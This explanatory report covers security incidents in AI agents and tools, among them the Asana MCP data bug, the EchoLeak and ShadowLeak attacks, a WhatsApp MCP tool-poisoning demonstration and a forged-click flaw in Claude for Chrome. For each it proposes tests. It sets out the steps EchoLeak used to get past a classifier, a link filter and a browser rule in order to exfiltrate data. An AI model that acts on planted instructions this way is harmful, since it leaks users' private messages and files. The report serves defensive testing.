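The line about length was a kind of accidental prompt contamination by Anthropic itself. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline because the test suite was too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

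### Other companies' data from Asana's tool server

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to their tasks and projects. The server didn't keep customers' data fully separate. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, a user could get data from other organizations, but only the types of data they were allowed to see at their own.

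Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug seems to have been part of the first release, and that there is no indication that anyone exploited it or viewed another customer's data. Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The company notified every customer with a user of the server, so this figure probably counts possible exposures rather than confirmed leaks.

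Asana's status notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the interruption on 5 June as maintenance and did not mention a bug until 16 June. For those eleven days, a customer testing an agent had no reason to recheck results from May.

UpGuard does not describe Asana's testing. Asana's documentation page, *MCP Server*, called the server an experimental beta and warned of "bugs, errors, or unexpected results".

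The test for this bug needs two invented customers. The testers put a unique phrase in each one's projects, log in as the first customer and call every tool that reads data. The test fails if the second customer's phrase appears anywhere in the results. A test environment with only one customer could never reveal the bug.

They should run this check on the server itself, without a model, because an agent that receives another company's task might leave it out of its summary, and the answer would look fine. The agent might also treat the task as the user's own and act on it, in which case the access-control bug would cause accidental contamination.

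### An email that could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search the emails and files that its user is allowed to read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on it, later named EchoLeak, that began with an ordinary-looking email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack took effect when the victim asked Copilot about a subject that the email mentioned. To make that likely, the email could mention employee onboarding or leave of absence, for example, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

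Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, use public information to reconstruct how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards:

1. A classifier looked for planted instructions. The email was worded as a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but not the version that puts the address on a separate line.
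3. The attack made Copilot write the address of an image instead of a link, with the stolen data inside the address. The chat window loads images automatically, so the user didn't need to click.
4. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The attackers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch the outside address for them.

Aim Security reported the attack to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. Microsoft says no attacker reached users' data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores rate how bad an attack could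 be and are not evidence that one took place.

Reddy and Gujral don't describe Microsoft's tests before the release, but testers had examples to work from. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In that attack, planted text makes a model put private data into a link.

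The second safeguard was the easiest to test. A programmer can list the ways to write a link or image in Markdown and check that the filter removes each one, without running a model.

A test of the whole product could have been misleading. If a tester had got as far as the third step, with an image on the attacker's own site, the classifier and the link filter would both have failed, but the browser rule would have stopped the image from loading. A tester who counted only stolen data would have recorded a failed attack and missed the two broken safeguards. Testers therefore need to check each safeguard with the others switched off, as well as all of them together.

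For the combined test, testers can put a fake secret in a file and check whether it arrives at a server they control. The server is the right place to check because systems on the user's side may not record the request. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, the request came from the service's own machines, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or their company's logs. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025. Here too, the evidence is a demonstration rather than a known theft.

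Reddy and Gujral recommend turning every attack that testers discover into a regression test. They also compare defences that might have stopped EchoLeak, but they didn't reproduce the attack, so the comparison is theoretical.

### A tool description that changed after approval

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) connected an agent to two MCP servers, one trusted and one controlled by an attacker. The trusted server could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker's server offered a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`, with a harmless description that the user approved.

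The next time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different tool description, with instructions for the agent to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and include the user's recent chats. Hosts didn't tell users about the change, and the agent never had to call the attacker's tool.

The host still asked the user to confirm the message. But the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", and the user had to scroll right to see the stolen chats. A test that checked whether the host asked for confirmation would have passed.

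The researchers then removed the attacker's server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. Their first version didn't work. The attack leaked the user's contacts after they started the message with characters that imitated the end of a record in the tool's output, so that what followed looked less like part of a message. A tester who had tried only the first version might have concluded that the agent resisted planted messages.

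Invariant Labs found the weakness by building the attack and reported no success rate, so the experiments show only that the attack could work. The company sells protection against such attacks. It doesn't say what tests the makers of the host or the WhatsApp server had run. But testing the WhatsApp server alone would not have exposed the first attack, because that server did what the agent asked.

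Two checks in ordinary code would help. The host can save a fingerprint of each tool description when the user approves it, and refuse to load the tool if the fingerprint changes. A test of this check would alter one word of a description and restart the server. The host can also compare the recipient of each message with the person the user named. This check also works against the planted message, which involves no change to a tool description.

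### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, can work with the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. It has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The firm Manifold Security found that the extension doesn't check whether a person made the click, and that another extension can fake a click with six lines of code (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

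The other extension needs access to Anthropic's website, claude.ai. By default the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode the task runs without approval, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Manifold Security reported the flaw through Anthropic's bug bounty in May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed them as resolved. It had responded to an earlier flaw partly by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* observes that this changed what a caller could ask for but not who could ask. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that the vulnerable code was still there eight updates later, in the version of 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed the flaw, which had no patch as of 14 July.

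Anthropic tests the extension against planted text, but those tests don't cover this attack because it uses none. The model receives one of Anthropic's own tasks, which appears to come from the user, so even a model that ignored every prompt injection would carry out the task.

The missing test is short. Browsers mark clicks generated by a script, so a programmer can generate one and check that no task starts. If Anthropic had turned the May report into such a regression test, the test would have failed on all eight updates. The difficulty was in checking that the repair covered the bug's cause, rather than in finding the bug.

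Constantin's article discusses three other disclosures from the same ten days in July. Adversa AI lists their subjects as ChatGPT's connections to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions. According to the article's headline, the same flaw caused all four. That explanation seems too simple for Claude for Chrome, an extension whose code lacked an ordinary check unrelated to how a model reads text.

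### How often planted text turns up

Demonstrations don't show how often agents encounter planted instructions in normal use. To estimate that, researchers have to count both the planted instructions they find and everything they searched.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google's researchers searched an archive that gathers two to three billion web pages a month, concentrating on static sites such as blogs and forums and leaving out social media. They looked for known prompt injection attacks, so they could have missed unfamiliar ones. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes their finding that most of the people who wrote the attacks seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but the researchers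 thought these were unlikely to work.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses part of the same archive, Common Crawl, for October 2025. It adds 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. The researchers chose these snapshots because each contained at least one sign of prompt injection, so only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common prompt injection is.

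Even an exact rate for web pages would differ from the rate agents encounter. An archive counts every page equally, but agents may read some far more often than others. It also contains no private email, through which EchoLeak would have arrived, and no customer records like the airline's.

A low attack success rate can still matter to a company with many users. Suppose one page in a million contains a planted instruction, and a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, reading 20 pages for each. They will read two million pages a day and encounter about two planted instructions. If 2% of those succeed, the company will have a successful attack about every 25 days. These numbers are invented, and an attacker who targets one company can make successful attacks much more frequent.

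*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for planting instructions. The security company Proofpoint has seen such tools advertised on closed forums, some by subscription, and thinks attackers are preparing new techniques, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). The advertisements are evidence of a market, but they don't show how many buyers have attacked anyone or how often those attacks succeeded.

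The airline could estimate how common planted instructions are by having people read a random sample of the remarks in its reservations. People can recognise an instruction even if it avoids the phrases a filter looks for. If they read 3,000 remarks and find no planted instructions, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of remarks that contain one. At that limit, a database of a million remarks would still include about 1,000 with planted instructions.
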